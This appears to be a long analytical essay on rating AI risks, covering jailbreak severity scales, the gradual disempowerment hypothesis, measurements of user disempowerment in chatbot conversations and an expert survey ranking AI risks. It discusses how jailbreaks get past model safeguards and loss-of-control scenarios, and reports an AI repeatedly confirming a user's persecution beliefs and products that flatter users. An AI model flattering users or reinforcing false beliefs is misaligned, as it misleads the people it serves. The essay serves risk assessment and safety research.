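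Raters could reduce this problem by reporting both the gain over today's tools and the gain over those available on a fixed date. A developer can use the first figure to help decide how urgently to respond to one jailbreak, and a government can use the second to help see whether attackers' abilities are growing overall.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal and other scales

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI developers. According to its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published a safety framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. In November 2026 the Forum proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares the system to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The article's headline lists three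 criteria: capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

These criteria roughly match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The headline doesn't include the fourth, discoverability, which can change overnight if somebody posts a secret technique online. A scale without discoverability would give more stable ratings, but they wouldn't change after a leak. The proposal comes from an industry body, whereas Anthropic's draft comes from one company and its partners. That may help developers agree on a shared scale, but the scale still wouldn't be independent of them.

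Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will lack credibility, and would prefer one run by an outside organization such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general, including data poisoning and misaligned agents. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that project.

CNAS wants the US government to make its own assessments on four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks and diffusion are similar to Anthropic's capability gain and discoverability, but depth has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation or while the model carries out a long task as an agent. This matters because an attacker who can keep an agent working for hours may need much less skill than one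 who gets a single forbidden answer.

An older scale from the AI security program 0DIN defines breadth differently again. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* computes a score out of 10 from the shares of vendors, models and subjects that a jailbreak affects, plus the average quality of its output:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × quality)

A jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with an average quality of 80%, scores 6.95. Three of the four terms measure breadth and together account for 70% of the maximum score. No term measures what an attacker gains over existing tools. A technique that gets harmless but forbidden answers from every model could therefore score higher than one that gets dangerous answers from a single model.

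### Whether a breadth axis solves the granularity problem

Scoring breadth explicitly is better than leaving it implicit in a label. "AI-enabled cyberattack" looks likelier than "attack with a stolen model" partly because of the wording of the list. By contrast, a jailbreak that works on twenty kinds of attack is actually more useful to a criminal than one that works on a single kind, and a tester can check how many kinds it works on. Within cybersecurity, the breadth axis lets raters compare narrow and universal jailbreaks while accounting for their difference in scope.

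The breadth score still depends on how raters divide up the tasks. Anthropic gives cross-site scripting and SQL injection as two examples of vulnerability types, but both involve slipping unwanted instructions into a website's input, so a rater with a coarser list could count them as one. Developers would need a shared list of tasks before they could compare breadth scores.

The score also depends on what raters count as one jailbreak. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, with invented cut-offs that put totals of 5 to 8 at level 2 and totals of 9 to 12 at level 3. Raters may receive a technique that works on four types of attack as one report or as four.

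| | One report | Each of four reports |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 3 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |
| Level | 3 | 2 |

A developer that responds immediately to level 3 findings but takes a week to respond to level 2 findings would treat the same discovery differently depending on how the researchers wrote it up. Reviewers could connect the four reports and raise the level, but only if they saw them together.

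Jailbreaks could be counted the way software flaws are, with one identifier for each flaw that developers can fix independently. Four reports would then count as one jailbreak if a single fix stops them all. Engineers may not know whether one fix is enough until they have built it, so some ratings would have to change later.

Sources define terms such as "universal" differently. In 2025 Anthropic described universal jailbreaks as techniques that extract detailed information for most questions within a domain. CNAS reserves the top of its universality axis for jailbreaks that work in several domains, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A jailbreak that works across nearly all of cybersecurity but in no other domain would therefore be universal by Anthropic's definition but reach only the middle of the CNAS axis.

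### Whether a sum can give exponential levels

The four scores are ordinal: they rank jailbreaks but don't measure how far apart they are. A 4 for discoverability is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding such scores can produce exponential levels only under fairly strict conditions.

Let g, b, e and d be the scores for capability gain, breadth, ease and discoverability, and suppose that each extra point on an axis multiplies the expected harm by a fixed factor. Then

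harm = c × r₁^g × r₂^b × r₃^e × r₄^d

where c is a constant and the four r's are the factors for the four axes. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log(harm) = log c + g log r₁ + b log r₂ + e log r₃ + d log r₄

If all four factors are equal, the logarithm of the harm rises linearly with the total g + b + e + d. With a factor of 1.5 and levels four points wide, each level is about five times as serious as the one below, which fits Anthropic's aim. Adding points can therefore produce exponential levels, but only if every point multiplies harm by the same amount, within and across all four axes. Anthropic describes its exponential levels as an intention.

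The errors can be large if a point multiplies harm by different factors on different axes, for example by 10 on capability gain and by 2 on every other axis.

| | Secret expert tool | Well-known helper |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 0 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |
| Harm | 160,000 × c | 1,280 × c |

Both jailbreaks have the same total and therefore the same level, even though one is 125 times as harmful as the other. Reviewers could raise the secret tool's level but could not lower the well-known helper's, even if they agreed it was too high.

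Capability gain and breadth mostly describe a jailbreak's possible consequences, while ease and discoverability mostly describe how soon or how likely an attack is. Adding the four scores has the same drawback that Kaplan and Garrick saw in multiplying probability by severity, since a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can get the same number. Publishing the four scores next to the level would preserve most of the information lost by adding them. A government could then see that the secret tool would be devastating if it leaked, and that preventing a leak is the more urgent task.

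Anthropic could also test the levels by showing experts pairs of jailbreaks without their scores, asking how many times worse one is than the other, and checking whether a difference of one level usually corresponds to "several times". If the answers varied widely, the levels could still be used to sort incoming reports, but nobody should multiply or average them.

### What software security learned from its own scores

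Software security has used CVSS for almost two decades, long enough to show how people misuse a severity score. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, base metrics describe features of a flaw that stay the same over time and across users, threat metrics describe features that change over time, and environmental metrics describe features particular to one user. If a user fills in only the base metrics, the score is calculated using worst-case values for the other two groups.

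The CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding the threat and environmental metrics. But Resilient Cyber reports that the US federal government and much of the private sector for years relied mainly on base scores to set repair deadlines. A flaw with a high score could be scheduled for repair first even if nobody was attacking it and the affected computer wasn't connected to the internet. The article cites research finding that choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random.

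Two later systems fill some of the gaps. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber says that organizations using it can cover the same amount of risk with an eighth of the repair work of a CVSS-based strategy. However, EPSS doesn't account for how important the affected computer is to its owner.

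Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree to recommend a response to a software flaw, based on whether attackers are already exploiting it, whether they can automate the attack and how much control a successful attack gives them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with SSVC, although the information SSVC requires is often incomplete.

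Log4Shell has ratings under all of these systems. Oracle lists a CVSS base score of 10.0, the maximum. Its EPSS probability was still 97.6% in February 2024, more than two years after the flaw became public, according to Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied*. The SSVC entry in GCVE's *CVE-2021-44228* records active exploitation, attacks that can be automated, and total technical impact. ReversingLabs' *CISA Log4j threat will linger for years* reports that a US review board told organizations to stay vigilant "for years to come".

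A jailbreak that finds Log4Shell today still gets level 0 on Anthropic's scale. This is consistent with the flaw's other ratings, including the 10, because those ratings measure how dangerous the flaw is, while Anthropic's level measures how much the jailbreak adds to that danger. Someone who saw only the 0 might leave a server unrepaired, while someone who saw only the 10 might ban a model for pointing out a flaw that every scanner can find.

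Anthropic's draft covers more than a CVSS base score does, because it includes capability gain and discoverability, which change over time. But none of its four axes measures whether criminals are using a jailbreak, or what the model can do where it is deployed. Resilient Cyber gives the example of one technique that works on both a customer service chatbot and a model with autonomous access to a company's production systems, where it is far more dangerous. Companies that use AI would have to adjust the rating themselves, and Resilient Cyber predicts that most won't, just as most didn't with CVSS.

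An equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks would be hard to build. EPSS uses data from security companies that watch for attacks across many networks, whereas attempts to jailbreak a commercial model appear mainly in its developer's logs. Developers would have to share records of misuse, and nobody has comparable records for open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

A decision tree like SSVC would be easier to adopt, and it suits the choice the government faced in June. Officials could have asked whether anyone was using the jailbreak to cause harm, whether it let people do anything they couldn't do with other tools, and how soon a fix would be ready. CNAS lists responses ranging from fixing the jailbreak, to limiting access to users with a verified identity, to cutting off public access. The government's directive led to the public losing access while the severity was still in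 dispute. Anthropic later trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how much the fix lowers the overall risk.

### Comparing a level 3 with risks outside cybersecurity

A level 3 on Anthropic's scale means "high" among cyber jailbreaks. It doesn't correspond to any number of deaths or dollars, so readers can't use it to tell whether the jailbreak is worse than a biased hiring system or a faulty medical model. The scale doesn't cover all computer crime either, because Anthropic's cyber classifiers exclude fraud and scams that don't involve malware. If biologists wrote a similar scale for their own field, a level 3 on it could be a hundred times as harmful as a level 3 in cybersecurity, and readers couldn't tell that from the numbers.

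Natural units such as dollars make some comparisons possible. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the nonprofit FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. In any of the three fields, breaking a safeguard for $3,000 costs ten times as much as breaking one for $300, whereas level 3 on a rating scale isn't three times level 1. But the price of breaking a safeguard doesn't measure the resulting harm, since a cheap jailbreak may unlock nothing useful.

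The four axes make little sense for gradual disempowerment, which often has no attacker and involves no secret technique for one to discover. It would score low on discoverability and ease of weaponization, and the total would make a potentially permanent loss of human influence look mild.

To put a jailbreak on a mixed list, a rater has to restate it as a scenario with an outcome, a period and a set of safeguards, such as "criminals use this jailbreak before the end of 2027, with the developer's current safeguards, and cause at least $100 million of damage". The four scores help the rater assess this scenario, since capability gain and breadth affect the possible damage, and ease and discoverability affect how many people could attempt the attack. The rater also needs to know how many criminals want to try, what else they need and how well their targets can defend themselves, which testing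 the model alone can't show.

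## Rating a broad, slow hazard such as gradual disempowerment

The case for gradual disempowerment rests mostly on an argument about how societies work, not on tests, so a rater has to judge each claim and then estimate how likely the whole sequence of events is.

### The argument and its critics

Kulveit and colleagues make six core claims, which can be condensed into a chain of four:

- **Dependence:** the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they need people.
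- **Replacement:** AI removes that need.
- **Reinforcement:** as each system drifts away from what people want, it pushes the others in the same direction.
- **Lock-in:** by the time the loss of influence is obvious, people can no longer reverse it.

The evidence that businesses and states depend on people is mostly historical. Workers have received about 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP) for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so businesses have had to hire people and sell to them. States funded by oil revenue instead of taxes can become less accountable to their citizens. Even a totalitarian state needs human police, who can refuse an order.

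*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* points out that a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy already can't reliably get one company to switch off one data center. Critics could reasonably say that weak public control is nothing new. That objection applies more to the loss of voting power than to the loss of governments' dependence on their citizens, because a government that ignores its voters still needs them to work and pay taxes. A bigger weakness in the case for gradual disempowerment is that no society has ever been able to do without human labor, and even oil states, which come closest, still need people to run them.

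Competition pushes companies to replace workers with AI systems, which they can copy, run day and night, and use without most of the costs that labor law attaches to employees. If people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer train for it, which makes the takeover more likely.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, raises the most detailed objections. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, competition between copies could push wages down to the cost of running each copy, or governments could tax the wages heavily. People with money would still decide which books and films succeed, even if AI made all of them. And the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI systems to warn them before they lost control. On this view, a few people would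 probably end up with most of the power.

The notes also consider futures in which everyone loses power even though technical alignment is solved, meaning that AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. They rate such futures about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by contrast, the blogger thezvi treats the loss of human control as the default even with alignment solved, because people would voluntarily hand over more and more power. As a historical argument against relying on ownership, Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position.

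*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also develops a more convincing version of the hypothesis than the original. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete to sell products that subtly flatter their users. Customers come to accept that AI systems spend some resources on their own aims. A minority insists on truthful AI, but they deploy less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. The AI systems are slightly misaligned, but none of them seeks power.

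Much of this disagreement is about who has to lose influence. According to the notes, most people could lose it to a small elite, and the only doubtful part is that the elite would lose it too. A rater who counts rule by a few dozen people as disempowerment can accept nearly all of these objections and still give a high rating.

Delegation may also be good for people. According to the notes, well-aligned AI could make better decisions than humans, who are often selfish or incompetent. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helpful uses of AI and harmful displacement as an open research question. Estimating harm therefore requires more than estimating how much people will delegate to AI.

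AI may replace human workers suddenly even if it improves steadily. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), if firms find it best to mix people and machines, the human share of their work falls steadily as AI improves. But if every firm is either all human or all machine, the human firms can disappear suddenly once machine production becomes cheaper. Employment figures might then look healthy until shortly before the collapse.

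Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can reinforce one another's problems instead of keeping one another in check. For example, a government that taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income would solve the economic problem, because people could buy what they need. But it would worsen the political problem, because people would depend on the state for money while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes.

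Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include only feedback that worsens the danger and leave out resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. Many people whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organize. He also expects AI to spread differently in the United States, the European Union and China, so a single worldwide outcome is less likely.

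Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect that police with advanced AI could predict and stop unrest. They also warn that countries that hold back could fall behind economically, so that the states whose people have the least influence would have the strongest economies. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, so his examples are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. Resistance could also lead to violent conflict, so a rater who lowers the estimate for gradual disempowerment because they expect resistance may need to raise the estimate for another entry on the list.

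*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a sequence that leads to lock-in. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills needed to challenge its decisions, and they keep their voting rights but have little power to change anything by voting. A society could interrupt this sequence at several points, for example by requiring officials to practice working without AI.

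*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that much of the work on this slow hazard can wait, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect small losses of control until they have already given up their authority. Better measurement could narrow this disagreement, since waiting is reasonable only if somebody would notice the early steps.

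### Decisive and accumulative risks

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The decisive kind is caused by one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a trivial goal. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

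Her example of an accumulative catastrophe is set in 2040. Years of AI-generated propaganda, insecure household devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have left society fragile. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust one another fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The cyberattack happens on a specific date, but it only partly explains the collapse, because a healthier society would have recovered. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an attack on that scale. In a resilient society, such an attack might have a 0.1% chance of causing collapse, so the yearly risk of collapse is 0.01%. In a fragile society, the chance might be 5%, so the yearly risk is 0.5%. If a resilient society becomes fragile, its risk grows fiftyfold, but an incident database would show no change because attacks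 are as frequent as before.

Gradual disempowerment is even harder to date because it can happen without a triggering event. No single election or company merger would mark when people lost their influence, and historians could disagree about which decade it happened in.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the accumulative model is too complex to be useful for prediction. She replies that complexity is an advantage, since it encourages people to monitor how harms interact and to look for early warnings. That is a good reason to monitor, but it doesn't give a rater a probability. She accepts that researchers still have to develop and validate models of these interactions. Jedlička's complaint about missing resistance also applies to Kasirzadeh's scenario.

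Accumulative risks also overlap with other entries on a list of risks. Surveillance, manipulation and job losses usually have their own entries, but they are also parts of an accumulative collapse. The entry for the collapse should therefore count only the extra harm that occurs when they combine.

### Turning the hazard into something people can rate

Before estimating a probability, raters need to agree on an end state, because writers use similar language for very different ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a path that ends with people unable to afford their basic needs. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and of any realistic way to restore it, which could happen while people remain prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch,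 who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would go extinct by gradually ceding control to artificial general intelligence after its development. He expected the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050.

Nobody can check by a fixed date whether a loss is permanent, so raters need an observable end state. Even "by 2050, most democracies can't take back major decisions that they have handed to AI" needs a test. Raters could agree that a country meets this description if its government tries to return such decisions to human officials but gives up within two years because essential services fail. If no government tries, raters could use a realistic exercise instead.

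The next step is to split the path into a few conditional steps, each with an indicator that somebody could track. The probability of the whole path is

P(path) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

The table applies this to most democracies. The percentages are invented.

| Step | Indicator | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. By 2040, AI makes most major decisions in government and large companies | Share of major decisions that AI makes | 40% | 60% | 80% |
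| B. Given A, the state no longer gets most of its revenue from people's work | Share of taxes that comes from wages | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| C. Given A and B, votes and court rulings rarely change what the AI systems do | Share of human overrides that take effect | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| D. Given A, B and C, attempts to take decisions back have failed by 2050 | Results of exercises without AI | 10% | 30% | 50% |
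| Whole path | | 0.24% | 3.6% | 16.8% |

The high end of the final range is 70 times the low end. The range would be narrower if the errors in the four steps were independent, because a rater would rarely be too high or too low on all four. But a rater who is generally pessimistic about AI will probably give high figures at every step, so the wide range is a reasonable warning about how uncertain the estimate is.

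Raters who expect strong resistance should lower C and D in the table. Those who think people can safely respond later should lower D. Those who accept the reinforcement argument, that each loss of influence makes the next more likely, should raise the later figures.

Raters can easily forget the conditions. Someone might put C at 10% because courts and elections work reasonably well today, without considering how well they would work after A and B had happened. Using 10% instead of 40% lowers the middle estimate from 3.6% to 0.9%.

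### How splitting biases the answer

Dividing a path into many steps can make it look too unlikely, even when the answer for each step looks reasonable, because the errors multiply. Suppose there are five steps, each with a true probability of 95%, so the whole path has a probability of 77%. On yes-or-no questions, the pull toward equal shares is a pull toward 50%. If that pull has a weight of 0.2, a rater will state 86% for each step, and the product is only 47%.

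The same pull can instead produce an overestimate when the steps are unlikely. Two steps with a true probability of 5% each give a path with a probability of 0.25%. The rater would state 14% for each, which gives about 2%, or about eight times the true value. Multiplying steps produces an underestimate when raters are too cautious about steps that are nearly certain, and writers who want to make a hazard look unlikely can exploit this by adding such steps.

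A chain can also give too low an estimate because it covers only one route. In the example, a country could fail to take decisions back even though wages still fund most of the state, because no official remembers how to do the work. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise warn that blocking one pathway doesn't settle the overall risk until someone has examined the alternatives.

Listing more routes tends to push the estimate up, as the unpacking experiments would suggest. If ten independent routes each have a 3% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 26%. But routes to gradual disempowerment are unlikely to be independent, since most of them begin with large-scale delegation to AI. If three routes through the economy, culture and the state each have a 3.6% chance, the chance of at least one is 10.8% if they never occur together and 3.6% if they always do. If the three systems reinforce one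 another, the figure should be well below 10.8%.

A rater can check an estimate of the end state by making it both directly and through the steps, and publishing both figures. If they differ greatly, the rater should look for a missing route, a forgotten condition or a step that was treated as uncertain but is actually certain. Four or five steps are usually enough to separate the main disagreements.

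### What researchers have measured so far

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation. Some of these are ambiguous. For example, laws could become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI could make complex laws easier for citizens to understand.

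The largest measurement that uses the word "disempowerment" concerns individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the study mainly measures the potential for these outcomes.

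One AI model screened out largely irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. The most common severe rating was for the potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. In one pattern, the AI repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. In another, users asked for complete romantic messages and apparently sent them almost unchanged.

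These rates are low, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for distorted actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following an AI's advice may never return to mention it.

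The model's ratings have some uncertainty. Over 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but there are only four levels. A system that always gave a rating of "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", so this figure doesn't show how accurately the model identified severe cases.

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the study concerns distorted beliefs and values in individuals, while *Gradual Disempowerment* concerns humans losing control of society. Either can happen without the other, since a society can ignore people whose beliefs are accurate and whose values are authentic, or remain under human control while some of its members have delusions that a chatbot encourages. Sharma and colleagues describe the societal version as more permanent, structural and pervasive.

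The study's results by subject show why its rates are unsuitable for rating the societal hazard. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. But AI replacing human work is central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, and software is one of the areas where AI already does much of the work. A programmer who hands over an entire job could count as fully empowered in the study, because its definition excludes most loss of skill.

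Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two could be connected because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. The study didn't test this, but it found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This is some evidence that flattering products win in the market. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with this potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

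Two theoretical papers define disempowerment more precisely. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers one person who takes advice from an AI. Its index is

disempowerment = value the person could have achieved alone − expected value the person can achieve after the interaction

with both values judged by the person's original goals. It leaves out the possibility that the AI changes those goals, which is important for the cultural part of gradual disempowerment.

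*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) comes closer to the societal hazard because it studies a bystander who loses influence when an AI helps someone else. It measures how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. If the future is the same whatever the person does, the measure is zero, even if that future is pleasant. The measure can therefore detect a loss of influence that wealth or life expectancy would miss. Applying it to a country would require a model of how millions of people's actions shape the future. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* concludes that even for military systems alone, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework to define it clearly. It suggests that repeated measurements might then detect the problem early.

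### Keeping slow risks on a separate list

Another approach is to keep slow hazards off the scale used for sudden ones. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) places emergencies on a matrix by likelihood and impact, and covers chronic risks in a separate section. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, has 26 entries, ranging from terrorism to plant pests.

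For each risk, officials reviewed the literature, used scenarios and workshops to explore possible futures, and mapped how the risk might interact with others. The UK Government says the analysis "is not about predicting the future". It advises organizations to pick several chronic risks, write short scenarios in which those risks combine, and work through the consequences over 20 years or more. One of its examples combines AI-designed ransomware with a shortage of cybersecurity workers.

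This approach lets governments include a hazard like gradual disempowerment in their planning without inventing a probability for it or marking it down because little of the damage will occur within a year or two. Mapping interactions between risks also suits accumulative risks, whose danger comes largely from how they combine.

But a separate list doesn't rank the risks, so readers can't tell whether AI deserves more attention than foodborne disease, or whether either deserves more than a sudden emergency. The 26 entries also differ in breadth. All the "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" share one entry, while disinformation and the dominance of global technology companies each have their own. Gradual disempowerment could involve all three, so no single team is clearly responsible for it.

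Sorting by topic can also put a fast risk on the slow list. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about whether the next *National Risk Register* would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis replied, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the register already refers to AI as a chronic risk and that the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers it. That classification suits gradual disempowerment, but a decisive loss of control could happen within days and would need an emergency plan. A government with separate lists for fast and slow risks should therefore split AI risks by speed before assigning them to a list.

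Indicators like those in the table would make a slow list more useful, because officials could act when one of them changed quickly. The UK Government plans to publish its next analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which may be too long to wait if AI suddenly replaces whole industries. Two lists also need two budgets, and whoever divides the money between them has to compare slow risks with fast ones, even if the two kinds are never rated against each other.

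## Asking experts to rate many risks on one scale

One way to compare slow risks with fast ones is to ask many experts to rate both on the same scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did this with 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. This clears up disagreements that come only from misread definitions, and makes it harder for famous experts to sway the rest.

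### How the experts rated the risks

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. To qualify, a person needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance.

The risks were the 24 subdomains of MIT's AI Risk Repository. Each expert rated the severity of only the risks they said they were familiar with, about eight on average. A different group of experts therefore rated each risk, with group sizes ranging from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

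For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

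MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm. The table shows four of them.

| Level | Injury and death | Financial loss | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
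| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or worse |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy | Global loss of privacy |

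The other six are damage to infrastructure, damage to property, damage to the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, and violations of human rights. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached.

### The five risks at the top

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The last column gives the chance of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations.

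| Risk | Panel | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

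The mean severities are nearly identical, but the highest chance of catastrophe is 1.7 times the lowest. An invented example shows how two risks can have the same mean severity but very different chances of catastrophe.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0% | 10% |
| Minor | 10% | 15% |
| Substantial | 40% | 20% |
| Severe | 40% | 25% |
| Catastrophic | 10% | 30% |
| Mean severity | 3.5 | 3.5 |

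The mean counts every step up the scale as one point, although most steps multiply the financial loss by about 100. If a typical severe harm costs $1 billion and a typical catastrophe costs $1 trillion, the expected loss is about $100 billion for risk A and $300 billion for risk B, nearly all of it from catastrophes. Anyone who mainly wants to reduce total damage should therefore look at the chance of catastrophe first.

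The order changes if they do. Power centralization moves ahead of competitive dynamics, and false information falls behind at least one risk that isn't in the table, AI misalignment, in which AI systems act against human goals or values. The chance of catastrophe from misalignment fell by 8 points to 9% under pragmatic mitigations, so it must have been about 17% under business as usual. MIT's online tool, *Severity Rankings*, lets readers switch between the two orders. It can also replace the 24 ratings with averages for the seven broad domains that contain them.

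Small differences in the table mean little. Dangerous capabilities is half a percentage point above weapons and cyberattacks, but both intervals are about ten points wide. Even the intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap slightly. The averages also hide a lot of disagreement, which Saeri and colleagues found was greatest about the likelihood of a catastrophe. If one expert in five gives a risk an 80% chance of catastrophe and the others give it 5%, the average is 20%, which matches no expert's estimate.

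The ranking also depends on the assumed safeguards. With pragmatic mitigations, competitive dynamics drops to 7%, below environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), neither of which is in the top five under business as usual. Experts may think races between developers are easier to slow than the growth of data centers. Saeri and colleagues point out that risks with high ratings also have more room to fall, and that their study can't separate the two explanations.

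### When one harm fits several entries

Saeri and colleagues treat weapons and cyberattacks as a separate risk from dangerous capabilities. The first covers people deliberately using AI to attack, and the second covers AI abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Misuse therefore falls under both, and Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon "plausibly belongs in both". These two risks, which are among the three tied for first place, may partly reflect the same fear.

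In their written comments, experts also cited the war in Ukraine to support high ratings for three different risks: dangerous capabilities (because of drones that use AI), disinformation, and the loss of a shared sense of reality. One expert justified a high rating for false information by the cost of scams, but the study defines false information as something AI systems spread inadvertently and has a separate entry for fraud and scams. Nobody can tell from the averages how many other experts counted scams as false information, but this may have helped put false information in the top five.

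Several entries are causes of other entries, such as competitive dynamics, a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems too early. Experts handled such causes in opposite ways:

- One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to races and unsafe deployment.
- Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because the resulting harms belong under other entries.
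- A third described the risks of many AI systems interacting as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk.

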